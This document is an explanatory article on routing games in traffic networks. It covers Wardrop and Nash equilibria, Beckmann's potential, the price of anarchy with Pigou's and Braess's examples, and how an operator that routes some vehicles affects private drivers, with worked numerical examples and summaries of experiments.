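# Routing games and Wardrop equilibria: how an operator's routing of some vehicles changes congestion for private drivers

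## Background: a road network as a game

A routing game is a model of traffic in which each driver chooses a route through a network of roads, and every road takes longer to cross as more vehicles use it. Each driver's best route therefore depends on the routes the others choose. Transport planners use these models to forecast how a new lane or bridge would change a city's traffic, and computer scientists apply nearly the same mathematics to data in communication networks.

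In the basic model, every driver chooses their own route. Later work adds an operator, such as a traffic authority, a navigation service or a robotaxi company, that chooses the routes of some vehicles. Private drivers make up the rest of the traffic and still take whichever route is fastest for them.

### Roads, trips and flows

A network consists of nodes, which are mostly junctions, and links, which are the stretches of road between them. Each trip has an origin and a destination. The modeller starts with a table of demand, which gives the number of vehicles travelling between each origin and each destination during some period, such as the morning peak hour. In the basic model demand is fixed, so nobody stays at home or takes the train because the roads are full. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes extensions without this restriction. A route is a chain of links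 from origin to destination, and the flow on a link is the number of vehicles whose routes include it. *Network Models of Route Choice* cites practical cases with over a thousand zones where trips begin and end, a million pairs of origin and destination, and a billion routes in use.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, a graduate textbook (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), gives a much smaller example with four junctions and six roads. Forty vehicles travel from junction 1 to junction 4, and sixty from junction 2 to junction 4. If each group splits evenly over its available routes, the direct road from 2 to 4 carries fifty vehicles, thirty from junction 2 and twenty from junction 1. Crossing it takes 50 minutes plus one minute for each vehicle on it, for a total of 100 minutes. The other thirty drivers from junction 2 go through junction 3 and need 550 minutes.

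The total travel time is the sum, over the six roads, of the flow on each road multiplied by the time it takes to cross. Here it is 37,600 vehicle-minutes, which is also the sum of the hundred drivers' journey times. Total travel time is the usual measure of how congested a network is, and an operator that works for the public good tries to lower it.

The even split cannot last, because a driver with a 550-minute journey and a 100-minute alternative will switch. Each switch slows the alternative for the drivers already on it. This makes the situation a game in the technical sense, in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. The players are the drivers, the actions are routes, and each player wants a short journey.

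Boyles and colleagues' model assumes that drivers want the fastest route and know how long each route takes. Both assumptions are reasonable for commuters who make the same trip every day. Boyles and colleagues acknowledge that they would be poor assumptions for summer traffic around a national park, where visitors do not know the roads and may prefer a scenic route. Modellers also treat traffic as a fluid that can divide in any proportion, so a flow can be 12.5 vehicles and no single driver noticeably changes anyone's travel time.

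### How travel time grows with traffic

A travel-time function gives the time needed to cross a road as a function of the flow on it. Theorists call it a latency function and engineers a link performance function. The one in widest use comes from the United States Bureau of Public Roads, which introduced it in 1964:

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the time it takes to cross the road when it is empty, x is the flow and c is the capacity. To find t₀, an analyst can divide the length of the road by a typical free speed. *Using Ensemble Analysis to study the effects of Network Topology on Performance* (2020) uses a free speed of 48 kilometres an hour, so t₀ for an eight-kilometre road is ten minutes.

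On that road, a flow of half the capacity gives (0.5)⁴ = 0.0625, and the crossing takes 10 minutes and 6 seconds. At capacity it takes 11.5 minutes. At one and a half times capacity, the fourth power is 5.06 and the crossing takes 17.6 minutes. So filling the empty road to half its capacity lengthens each driver's crossing by six seconds, while adding the same number of vehicles to a road already at capacity lengthens it by about six minutes.

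Boyles and colleagues recommend reading x as the number of vehicles that want to use the road during the period, which can exceed capacity even though the number that get through cannot. The extra minutes then stand in for the time drivers spend in a queue. This is a rough substitute, and *Data Driven Traffic Assignment Through Density Based Road Specific Congestion Function Estimation* warns that the delays it predicts in very heavy traffic may be misleading.

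The constants 0.15 and 4 are meant for use with "practical capacity", an older measure equal to about 80 per cent of the most traffic a road can carry. Analysts often use the true maximum instead, which Boyles and colleagues call a surprisingly common mistake that makes congestion look milder than it is. For the ten-minute road at its true maximum flow, the correct capacity gives a travel time of 13.7 minutes, while the mistaken one gives 11.5. For analysts who prefer to work with the true maximum, the textbook cites a 1991 recommendation of 0.83 and 5.5 for freeways, which gives 18.3 minutes at the same flow. The exact minutes in any worked example are therefore unreliable, but the shape of the curve, nearly flat at first and then steep, is much safer to reason from.

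### The delay that drivers cause others

In economics, an externality is a harm that one person's decision causes other people. Factory smoke is the standard example, and congestion is another. A driver who joins a busy road considers their own travel time but ignores the delay they cause everyone else on it. That delay may be only a fraction of a second per vehicle, but it adds up over thousands of vehicles.

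The size of this effect follows from the travel-time function. One more vehicle raises the crossing time by t′(x), the slope of the function at the current flow, and x vehicles feel the increase, so the newcomer costs the others x · t′(x) in total. For the Bureau's function this works out at 0.6 t₀ (x/c)⁴, exactly four times the congestion delay that the newcomer suffers. The marginal cost of a vehicle is the sum of its own travel time and the delay it causes. On the ten-minute road:

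| Flow as a share of capacity | Own travel time (minutes) | Delay caused to others (minutes) | Marginal cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 11.5 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| 1.5 | 17.6 | 30.4 | 48.0 |

In the last row, most of the cost of the trip falls on other people.

Another example from Boyles and colleagues shows the consequences for route choice. In one hour, 7,000 drivers travel between the same two places, and each chooses one of two roads. The long road takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles an hour. The short road takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200. If all 7,000 took the short road, each trip would take well over two hours, so many drivers take the long one. Traffic settles when 3,376 vehicles use the long road and 3,624 use the short one. Both roads then take 21 minutes, so no driver can save time by switching.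 Transport researchers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium.

The two roads are now equally good for a driver choosing between them, but the choice affects other drivers. By the formula above, a driver on the short road adds about 44 minutes to the others' total travel time, and a driver on the long road adds about 4. A driver who moved from the short road to the long one would therefore save other people about 40 minutes, with almost no change to their own travel time. Private drivers have no reason to switch, but an operator might reduce total travel time by moving some of its vehicles to the long road.

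### Kinds of operator

An operator is whoever chooses the routes of a group of vehicles. The controlled share, α, is the group's fraction of all traffic, so at α = 0.1 the operator routes one vehicle in ten. Operators differ in their goals and in how reliably their vehicles follow the assigned routes.

A traffic authority wants less congestion for everybody, but it owns none of the cars and depends on drivers who comply. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes the usual approach, in which a central authority assigns routes to a fraction of travellers, who follow them. The authority chooses those routes based on how it expects the remaining, selfish travellers to respond. Researchers call this Stackelberg routing, after an economic model in which a leader moves first and followers react.

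A navigation service also gives advice, to customers who want a quick journey. If it shows each of them the current fastest route, they behave much like well-informed private drivers, and the service is hardly an operator. It becomes one when it deliberately spreads its users over several routes and sends some of them a slower way. How many users would accept a slower route is an empirical question.

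A fleet company decides where its vehicles go, so compliance is not in doubt, but it may not route them for the benefit of other drivers. The company bears the cost of its own vehicles' time, but not of anyone else's unless somebody makes it pay. Boyles and colleagues cite 1993 work by Orda and others on such players, who each control many vehicles and minimise their own total cost. A fleet could still, in principle, serve the public. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) works out routes for autonomous cars that reduce the inefficiency of the whole network, which includes human drivers.

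### Routing compared with tolls

Economists address externalities differently, by charging for them. A toll changes the price of a road but leaves the choice of route to the driver. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) studies a leader that sets tolls or similar parameters, and a large population of users that picks routes in response.

Suppose that in the example with 7,000 drivers the authority charges for the short road, and that drivers regard the charge as no better or worse than ten extra minutes. Traffic then settles with roughly 2,600 vehicles on the short road, which takes 13 minutes, and 4,400 on the long road, which takes 23. Total travel time falls by more than 8 per cent. The new pattern is stable, because a driver who left the long road would save ten minutes and pay for them. (Drivers may not be grateful. Counting the toll as time, every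 journey now costs 23 minutes where it used to cost 21, and the public gains only if the authority does something useful with the money.)

An operator can route vehicles without toll gates or an estimate of how much drivers value their time. However, its choices apply only to the vehicles it controls, while a toll applies to everyone who uses the road. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (2014) describes tolls and Stackelberg routing as the two most commonly studied techniques for influencing selfish drivers, and Stackelberg routing as much less effective than tolls at reducing inefficiency.

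### A short history

The study of routing games began with a few lines on congestion charging in Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). His example of two roads showed that drivers who each choose well for themselves can produce a poor result overall. *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) lists many people who took up the subject, including Frank Knight in the 1920s and William Vickrey and Milton Friedman after the war. Wardrop (1952) brought the problem to engineers in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*. Most of that paper concerns speeds, overtaking and traffic signals, but in a few pages Wardrop considers how traffic might divide over alternative routes and offers two criteria: equal journey times on all the routes in use, or the lowest possible average journey time. He admitted that nobody had yet studied a road network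 in enough detail to apply the theory. In 1956 Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten stated the problem for networks in general and proved that an equilibrium always exists. The idea of an operator came from telecommunications, where in 1997 Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda studied a network manager who routes part of the traffic to bring the whole system to its best state. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos then proved limits on how bad selfish routing can get (journal version 2002), and in 2001 Roughgarden published results on how much a leader can improve it. Research continues, and *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* appeared in November 2026.

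### What happens to everyone else

In the same example without the toll, an operator moves 500 of the 7,000 vehicles from the short road to the long one. If no other drivers react, the travel time on the short road falls from 21 minutes to 16, the time on the long road rises by about 45 seconds, and total travel time falls by 8.5 per cent, about as much as with the toll. But private drivers on the long road can now save almost six minutes by switching, and there is no toll to deter them. Once 500 of them have switched, both roads take 21 minutes again, and the operator has changed only which drivers use each road.

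## Wardrop equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

In the example with 7,000 drivers, traffic returned to its old pattern because only one split between the two roads leaves nobody with a reason to switch. Wardrop's first principle describes such a pattern, in which the journey times "on all the routes actually used are equal" and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Most later authors allow ties, requiring only that no unused route be faster. The principle applies separately to each pair of origin and destination, so two commuters with different trips can have very different journey times.

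Boyles and colleagues assume that drivers want the fastest route and know how long each one takes. The principle follows, because some drivers on a route will switch as long as another route is faster.

A pair of roads with simple travel-time functions makes this concrete. One unit of traffic has to get from one place to another. Road A takes 1/2 + a when a flow of a uses it, and road B takes 2b when a flow of b uses it, with a + b = 1. (A unit of traffic could be a thousand vehicles and a unit of time half an hour.) If everyone took A, the trip would take 1.5 while B stood empty and took no time at all. If everyone took B, the trip would take 2, against 1/2 on A. Both roads must therefore carry traffic, and their times must be equal:

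1/2 + a = 2(1 − a)

The solution is a = b = 1/2, and both roads then take exactly 1.

### Beckmann's potential

Solving an equation by hand works for two roads but not for a city with a billion routes. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's proof that an equilibrium always exists also supplied a practical way to find it. They defined a single quantity for the whole network, now known as Beckmann's potential, which is lowest at the equilibrium:

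Φ = Σ ∫₀ᶠ t(z) dz

The sum is over all roads, where f is the flow on a road and t is its travel-time function. For roads A and B, the potential is a/2 + a²/2 + b². Substituting b = 1 − a gives 1 − 3a/2 + 3a²/2, which is lowest at a = 1/2, the equilibrium found above.

This works in general because of how the potential changes when a tiny flow ε moves from one route, p, to another, q. The integral for each road that only q uses grows by ε times that road's current travel time, the integral for each road that only p uses shrinks by the same product, and the integrals for shared roads do not change. The potential therefore changes by ε times the difference between the travel time of q and that of p. At the minimum, no such move can lower the potential, so no route is faster than a route in use, which is Wardrop's condition.

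The potential is different from total travel time. At the equilibrium of A and B, the potential is 5/8 and total travel time is 1. The traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time is usually not the equilibrium. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* describes the potential as a mathematical construction without economic meaning. Drivers do not try to minimise it, but each driver who switches to a faster route lowers it.

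An equilibrium exists because the potential has a minimum when travel-time functions are continuous. In that case the potential is also continuous. The possible traffic patterns form a closed and bounded set, since flows cannot be negative and must add up to the demand, and a continuous function on such a set has a minimum.

If every road also gets strictly slower with each additional vehicle, there is only one set of equilibrium road flows. The potential is then strictly convex in the road flows, curving upwards like a bowl. If two different sets of flows both gave the lowest value, their average would give a lower one, which is impossible. If some roads don't get strictly slower, the flows may differ between equilibria, but Correa and Stier-Moses note that the travel times do not. For instance, if two parallel roads each take ten minutes however many people use them, any split of drivers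 between them is an equilibrium, and every trip takes ten minutes.

The equilibrium flow on each road usually does not determine the flow on each route. Suppose that drivers pass through a town halfway, with two identical roads leading to it and two identical roads leading onward. At equilibrium each road carries half the traffic. Everyone who arrives by the northern road could leave by the northern road, and everyone who arrives by the southern road could leave by the southern one. Everyone could also cross over, or a quarter of the traffic could take each of the four routes. The flow on every road is the same in all three cases. This ambiguity is normal in real networks because routes greatly outnumber roads. *Network Models of Route Choice* cites networks with a billion routes but only about ten thousand nodes and links. A planner can therefore rely on the model to determine how many vehicles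 use a bridge, but not where those vehicles came from.

Planners traditionally compute the minimum with the Frank–Wolfe method. It starts from any traffic pattern, finds the fastest route for each trip at current travel times, and constructs a second pattern in which everyone takes those routes. It then finds the mixture of the two patterns that has the lowest potential, and repeats from there. If all traffic starts on road A, the fastest route is B, and the best mixture puts half the traffic on each road, so one step is enough. In larger networks the method tends to zigzag as it gets close to the answer, but Correa and Stier-Moses report that most commercial software used it anyway.

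### The variational inequality

Equilibrium can also be written as a condition on travel times at their current values:

Σ t(f) · (x − f) ≥ 0 for every possible pattern x

Here f is the equilibrium flow on a road, x is the flow on that road in another pattern that serves the same trips, and the sum again runs over all roads. If travel times stayed at their equilibrium values, no other pattern would have a lower total travel time. Conditions of this form are called variational inequalities, and Correa and Stier-Moses credit this one to Smith.

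With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, for example, road A takes 1.1 and road B takes 0.8, for a total of 0.98. If those times stayed fixed, putting everyone on B would give a total of only 0.8, so this split does not meet the condition. At a = b = 1/2, both roads take 1, so every split gives a total of 1 at those times and the condition holds.

The inequality is useful where Beckmann's potential is not available. So far the travel time on a road has depended only on the flow on that road, but a driver who turns across an oncoming lane has to wait for a gap in it, while the oncoming drivers hardly notice the turn. When roads affect each other equally, a potential still exists. When the influence is lopsided, as it is here, there is generally no potential to minimise, and researchers work with the inequality directly. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic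 Autonomous Agents*, set out the standard conditions. A solution exists if travel times are continuous and the set of possible patterns is closed, bounded and convex. It is unique if travel times are strictly monotone, which means that for any two different patterns x and y,

Σ (t(x) − t(y)) · (x − y) > 0

Roughly speaking, the roads that gain traffic must on balance become slower compared with the roads that lose it.

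Yi and Wei need these tools because their network has two kinds of traveller. Human drivers minimise their own travel time, while autonomous vehicles choose routes by their effect on everyone's total travel time. The equilibrium is then not always unique. On two identical parallel roads, for example, half the traffic uses each road at equilibrium, but the autonomous vehicles can be in either half. Yi and Wei prove that the combined flow on each road is still unique for travel-time functions of the Bureau of Public Roads type, provided the power is the same on every road.

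### Small players and large ones

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. This resembles Wardrop's principle, and Correa and Stier-Moses credit Charnes and Cooper with noticing the connection first. How similar the two ideas are depends on the size of the players.

Wardrop's drivers are nonatomic, which means that each is too small to affect travel times. The current travel time on another road is therefore the time a driver would face after switching to it. With such drivers, a Wardrop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

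Atomic players are large enough to notice their own effect on travel times. Rosenthal proposed the version with discrete drivers in 1973, according to *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017). A driver considering a switch must count their own vehicle in the other road's traffic. Suppose three drivers use roads A and B, each making up a third of the traffic. With two on A and one on B, A takes 7/6 and B takes 2/3. Nobody switches, even though the times are far from equal, because a second vehicle would raise the time on B to 4/3. With 101 drivers, 51 take A and the gap between the two times shrinks to 0.015.

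A potential also exists when drivers are indivisible. Each road contributes t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n) instead of the integral, where n is the number of drivers on it. When one driver switches routes, the total over all roads changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the total keeps falling. There are a finite number of ways to assign drivers to routes, so the switching must stop. It stops when no driver can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

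A company with many vehicles is a third kind of player, because it can split its traffic between roads. It also cares about the delay that one of its vehicles causes another. Suppose that n companies of equal size share all the traffic on A and B, and that each minimises the total travel time of its own vehicles. Company i, with flows aᵢ and bᵢ, balances its traffic when

1/2 + a + aᵢ = 2b + 2bᵢ

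The added terms, aᵢ and 2bᵢ, are the delay that one more vehicle causes the company's other vehicles on that road. If all the companies split their traffic in the same way, the flow on A is (3n + 4)/(6n + 6):

| Number of companies | Flow on A | Time on A | Time on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 1.083 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 1.056 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 1.015 | 0.970 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 1.002 | 0.997 |
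| Private drivers only | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A company that routes all the vehicles bears every delay they cause, so it accepts unequal travel times across routes to keep the total down. With a hundred companies, almost all the delay that a vehicle causes falls on other companies' vehicles, and the result is nearly the Wardrop equilibrium. Haurie and Marcotte proved in 1985 that, in networks generally, the Nash equilibrium approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows. This is a good reason to treat a city's private drivers as a fluid. The result does not cover one large fleet among many private drivers, because the fleet stays large however many drivers there are.

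### Drivers who know less or care less

Real drivers do not satisfy the assumptions exactly. They cannot know this morning's travel times in advance, because those times depend on choices that thousands of other people have yet to make. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models commuters who rely on experience. Each remembers the last travel time on every route they have tried, and each day updates only the time for the route they took. A commuter can therefore remember a route as slow long after a jam has cleared. Some commuters also have an app that pools its users' travel times. In the model, users and non-users can end up on different routes, which can increase congestion.

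In Storch and colleagues' model, commuters choose each route with a probability proportional to e^(−βx), where x is the travel time they expect and β measures how strongly they respond to differences in expected time. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always take the route they expect to be fastest. The same formula gives a stochastic version of the Wardrop equilibrium, in which applying the formula to the travel times that the flows produce gives the same flows. In this equilibrium every route gets some traffic, however slow it is.

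Consider 18 vehicles, a main road that takes 6 + 2n minutes with n vehicles on it, and a side road that takes 12 + 3n. At the Wardrop equilibrium 12 vehicles take the main road and 6 the side road, and both roads take 30 minutes. With β = 1, the average number on the main road is 11.9 and the times are 29.7 and 30.4 minutes, which is hardly different. With β = 0.1 it is 11.1, and the main road takes 28.1 minutes against 32.8 for the side road. (Roads A and B would hide the effect. Their equilibrium is an even split, so it stays the same for every β.)

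Another variant, the boundedly rational equilibrium, assumes that drivers accept any route within some tolerance of the fastest. *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) justifies this assumption with empirical findings that drivers settle for an acceptable route. The model no longer makes a single prediction. With a tolerance of 0.1 on roads A and B, any flow on A between 0.467 and 0.533 is an equilibrium. Private drivers may therefore not react at all to an operator's change that stays within this range.

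Drivers may also care about something other than average travel time. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* describes a real-world driving experiment in which inexperienced drivers were more attracted to a fast but unreliable route than to a slower, reliable one. As they gained experience, they became more willing to take the reliable route. A modeller can add a penalty for unreliability, but Beckmann's method depends on adding up values for individual roads, and a route's penalty need not equal the sum of its roads' penalties.

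### Do people reach the equilibrium?

These definitions don't cover how drivers reach the equilibrium or whether they stay there. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, studied both questions in a laboratory in Bonn, using the main road and side road described above. Each of the 12 sessions had 18 participants, mostly students of law and economics, who chose a road in each of 200 rounds. They earned 40 points minus their travel time per round, so each would earn 10 points at equilibrium. In six sessions they learned only the travel time on the road they had taken, and in the other six they learned the times on both roads.

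On average, the prediction was almost perfect. The mean number of students on the side road was 5.98 in the first six sessions and 6.06 in the others, and the median was 6 in every session. But the number kept swinging widely to the end, with a standard deviation from round to round of between 1.5 and 1.9. Small deviations matter, because with eight students on the side road instead of six, the side road takes 36 minutes and the main road takes 26.

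The equilibrium fixes how many students take the side road but not which ones. There are 18,564 ways to choose six students out of 18, and the students could not talk to agree on one. They might have randomised instead, since the game also has a mixed equilibrium in which every student takes the main road with probability 58/85, or about 68 per cent, and the two roads are equally good on average. Selten and colleagues reject this explanation because random choice would have produced a standard deviation of 1.98 in the number of students on each road, above anything they observed, and 72 per cent more changes of road.

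About 44 per cent of students tended to change road after a bad round and stay after a good one, while 14 per cent tended to do the reverse, perhaps because they expected a crowd on whichever road had just been fast. In every session, students who switched more often earned less. Giving students feedback on both roads made the swings slightly smaller.

Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2015), in *Route vs. Segment*, also found that total traffic on each route can be steadier than individuals' choices. Participants switched routes more when they received no information during the trip, but the extra switches cancelled out, and the overall pattern of route choices did not differ significantly with and without the information.

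The swings could persist in a real city. If thousands of drivers varied their routes independently, the variations would largely cancel, but drivers who react to the same traffic report do not vary their routes independently. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026), published in *Management Science*, studied the effects of such information. The design and detailed results are in the *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2025).

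The experiment involved 48 groups of six people, 36 in China and 12 in the United States. A trip on route a cost each driver one point for every driver on it, and a trip on route b cost two. At equilibrium four drivers take a and two take b, and each trip costs 4 points. No other split has a lower average cost, so any average above 4 is a failure to coordinate. Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in varying order. The conditions differed in whether none, three or all six of the drivers learned after each round how many had used each route. Drivers who weren't told saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount to keep them from working out the traffic exactly.

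In the first two blocks of 40 rounds, the average costs were:

| Who received information | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| All six | 4.72 | 4.34 |

If six people each took route a with probability two thirds, without any learning, their average travel cost would be 4.67. Fully informed groups did slightly worse than this at first, because their members reacted to the same information and too many switched routes at once. By the end, their average cost was about halfway between those of random choice and perfect coordination. Across all three blocks, the two routes had equal travel costs in about a third of the early rounds with full information and just over half of the late ones. The late advantage of full information over none was clear in the Chinese groups but not statistically significant in the smaller American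 sample. As in Bonn, the average number of drivers on each route stayed close to the equilibrium throughout, with between 3.9 and 4.1 on route a.

Drivers in laboratory experiments choose between two roads and receive a clear score. Monnot and colleagues looked for evidence from a real city, using data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, in which students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The cleaned data cover the morning journeys of 15,875 students from home to school by car, bus or train.

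Most of the students had settled travel habits. Among those who used the same means of transport every day, about 94 per cent also took the same route. But about half of these students travelled by bus or train, and repeating a route by bus involves little choice.

It is harder to establish whether the habits were good. Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left in the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same kind of transport, private or public. They measured how much longer each student's trip took than the fastest in the group. The median difference was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean was about 6 minutes, while the average trip in the sample took around 29 minutes. At a perfect Wardrop equilibrium, the differences would be close to zero.

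These figures leave out the fastest student in each group, whose difference is zero by definition. Groups averaged about two and a half trips, so this removes roughly two trips in five and makes the typical loss look larger. Differences in walking distance or waiting at a bus stop also count as losses, but a faster route that no student in the group used is ignored. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), an earlier paper on the same data, describes typical behaviour as nearly optimal. That seems a little generous for a median gap of about a sixth of the average trip, though the traffic is clearly much closer to equilibrium than to disorder.

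If the same students were slow every day, they could have saved time by copying a neighbour. Monnot and colleagues found 230 groups with the same members on at least two days, and in 113 of them the same student was always fastest. This is weak evidence of a consistent difference, because in a group of two the same student would be fastest on both days half the time by chance alone. The data also don't show why a slower student stayed on a slower route. Some may not have known a better one, in which case information could change their choice. Others may have preferred a cheaper or cooler journey, or one with friends, in which case a navigation service that offered a faster route would make no difference.

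## The system optimum and the price of anarchy

At a Wardrop equilibrium no driver can save time by switching routes, but total travel time may still be much higher than necessary. The usual benchmark is the system optimum, the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time. An operator that routed every vehicle for the public good would choose this pattern.

Road A takes 1/2 + a units of time and road B takes 2b, where a and b are the flows on the two roads and a + b = 1. Total travel time is a(1/2 + a) + 2b², or 3a² − 7a/2 + 2 after substituting b = 1 − a. It is lowest at a = 7/12, where it equals 0.979, compared with 1 at equilibrium. A single company routing all the vehicles would choose this split. Drivers on A could then save a quarter of a unit of time by switching to B, so the split lasts only if something keeps them on A.

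At the system optimum, the two roads have different travel times but the same marginal cost. The marginal cost of a road is t + f · t′, a vehicle's own travel time plus the delay it causes others. This is 1/2 + 2a on road A and 4b on road B, and both equal 5/3 at a = 7/12. In any network, all used routes between two points have the same marginal cost at the system optimum, and no unused route has a lower one. Otherwise, as in the argument that puts the minimum of Beckmann's potential at the equilibrium, moving a little traffic to a route with a lower marginal cost would reduce total travel time. Conversely, any pattern that meets this marginal-cost condition is optimal if f · t(f) is convex on every road, as it is for the Bureau of Public Roads function.

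This is Wardrop's condition with marginal costs in place of travel times. The optimum is therefore the equilibrium of an imaginary network in which crossing each road takes t + f · t′, a fact used in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026). Beckmann's potential for that network is the total travel time of the real one, because the integral of the marginal cost from zero to f is f · t(f). A program that computes equilibria can therefore compute optima too. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) proposes using this in navigation apps. The app would look for the route with the lowest marginal cost instead of the fastest one, which would give users socially optimal directions, though they might not follow them.

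For the 7,000 drivers choosing between a long road and a short road, the optimum puts about 4,130 on the long road and 2,870 on the short one. The long road then takes 22.3 minutes and the short road 14.3, compared with 21 minutes on each at equilibrium, and total travel time is 9.4 per cent lower. A toll on the short road worth eight minutes, the difference between the two times, would produce this split, so the ten-minute toll considered earlier was slightly too high.

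The price of anarchy is total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. It is 1.02 for roads A and B, and 1.10 for the 7,000 drivers. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017, *When is selfish routing bad?*). The word "worst" matters in games whose equilibria differ in total travel time. With nonatomic drivers and fixed demand, all equilibria have the same travel times and so the same total.

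### Pigou's two roads

The standard example is a simplified version of Pigou's. One unit of traffic chooses between a wide road, where the travel time is always 1, and a narrow road, where the travel time is x when a flow of x uses it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and every trip takes time 1.

With a fraction x of drivers on the narrow road and 1 − x on the wide one, total travel time is x² + 1 − x. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where an extra driver adds the same amount to total travel time on either road (2x = 1). Half the drivers then take time 1 and the other half take time 1/2, for a total of 3/4. The equilibrium total is 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/(3/4) = 4/3.

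Nobody is worse off at this optimum than at equilibrium. The drivers on the wide road take as long as before, and the others save half their time. The optimum is still unstable, because each driver on the wide road could nearly halve their trip by moving. An operator that controls some of the vehicles can send them down the wide road, and the other drivers may then have no reason to undo the change.

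The result also depends on drivers knowing which road is which. *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (2025) points out that drivers without this knowledge would split evenly, which happens to be the optimum. In the paper's random networks, a certain degree of ignorance also produces the optimum when there are just enough fast roads to form a path across the network.

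### Braess's added road

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new road makes every trip slower. One unit of traffic travels from west to east, through either a northern or a southern junction. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes time x when x units of traffic use it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes time 1. The southern route has a wide road first and a narrow road second. At equilibrium half the traffic takes each route, and every trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2.

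Now the authority opens a link from the northern junction to the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can use the first narrow road, the link and the second narrow road, and arrive in 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1. Other drivers copy this until everyone takes the new route. Each narrow road then carries all the traffic and takes 1, so every trip takes 2. No driver gains by going back, because either old route now also takes 1 + 1 = 2.

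The optimum has not changed. If a fraction y of the traffic takes each of the old routes and the rest uses the link, total travel time is 2(1 − y)² + 2y. This is lowest at y = 1/2, when nobody uses the link. The total is then 3/2, and the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

The two examples have the same ratio but need different remedies. In Pigou's example, the optimum gives some drivers a trip twice as long as others', and closing either road leaves total travel time at 1. In Braess's example, every driver has the same travel time at the optimum, and the authority can reach it by closing the link, without directing anybody. Braess's example also depends on roads that join and divide. When all roads run side by side, adding one cannot make everyone slower, because that would require more traffic on every old road in use, and the number of vehicles has not changed.

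*Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* cites a 2006 proof by Roughgarden that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can reliably find such harmful roads for planners to close in networks in general. Planners can still test one road at a time.

### Why linear functions give at most 4/3

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3, the value that recurs above, when every travel-time function is linear, meaning a nonnegative constant plus a nonnegative multiple of the flow. This bound holds for networks of any size and shape, with any number of origins and destinations.

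José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later found a proof that takes only a few lines. Write C(f) for the total travel time of a pattern f, let f be the equilibrium, and let x be any other pattern that serves the same trips. By the variational inequality, no pattern has a lower total than f at the equilibrium travel times, so

C(f) ≤ Σ x · t(f) = C(x) + Σ x · (t(f) − t(x))

The last sum is the part that needs a limit. If a road takes k + m · f, its term in the sum is m · x(f − x). For a given f, the product x(f − x) is greatest at x = f/2, where it equals f²/4. The term is therefore at most m · f²/4, which is at most a quarter of f · t(f), the total time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives

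C(f) ≤ C(x) + C(f)/4

and so C(f) ≤ (4/3) · C(x). This holds for every x, including the system optimum.

Pigou's example has the worst possible ratio because every estimate in the proof is exact there. The travel time on the narrow road has no constant part, and at the optimum the road carries exactly half its equilibrium flow. On most real roads, travel time has a large constant part, since driving down an empty road takes time too, and this lowers the ratio.

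### Steeper functions

The same argument works for curves. If x · (t(f) − t(x)) is never more than a fraction β of f · t(f), the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − β). For polynomials with non-negative coefficients and highest power d, the worst case is a pure power, and the limit is

1 / (1 − d · (d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d))

| Highest power of the flow | Largest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 |
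| 2 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 3.51 |

The Bureau of Public Roads function has a power of 4, so on any network that uses it, total travel time under selfish routing is at most slightly more than twice the minimum possible.

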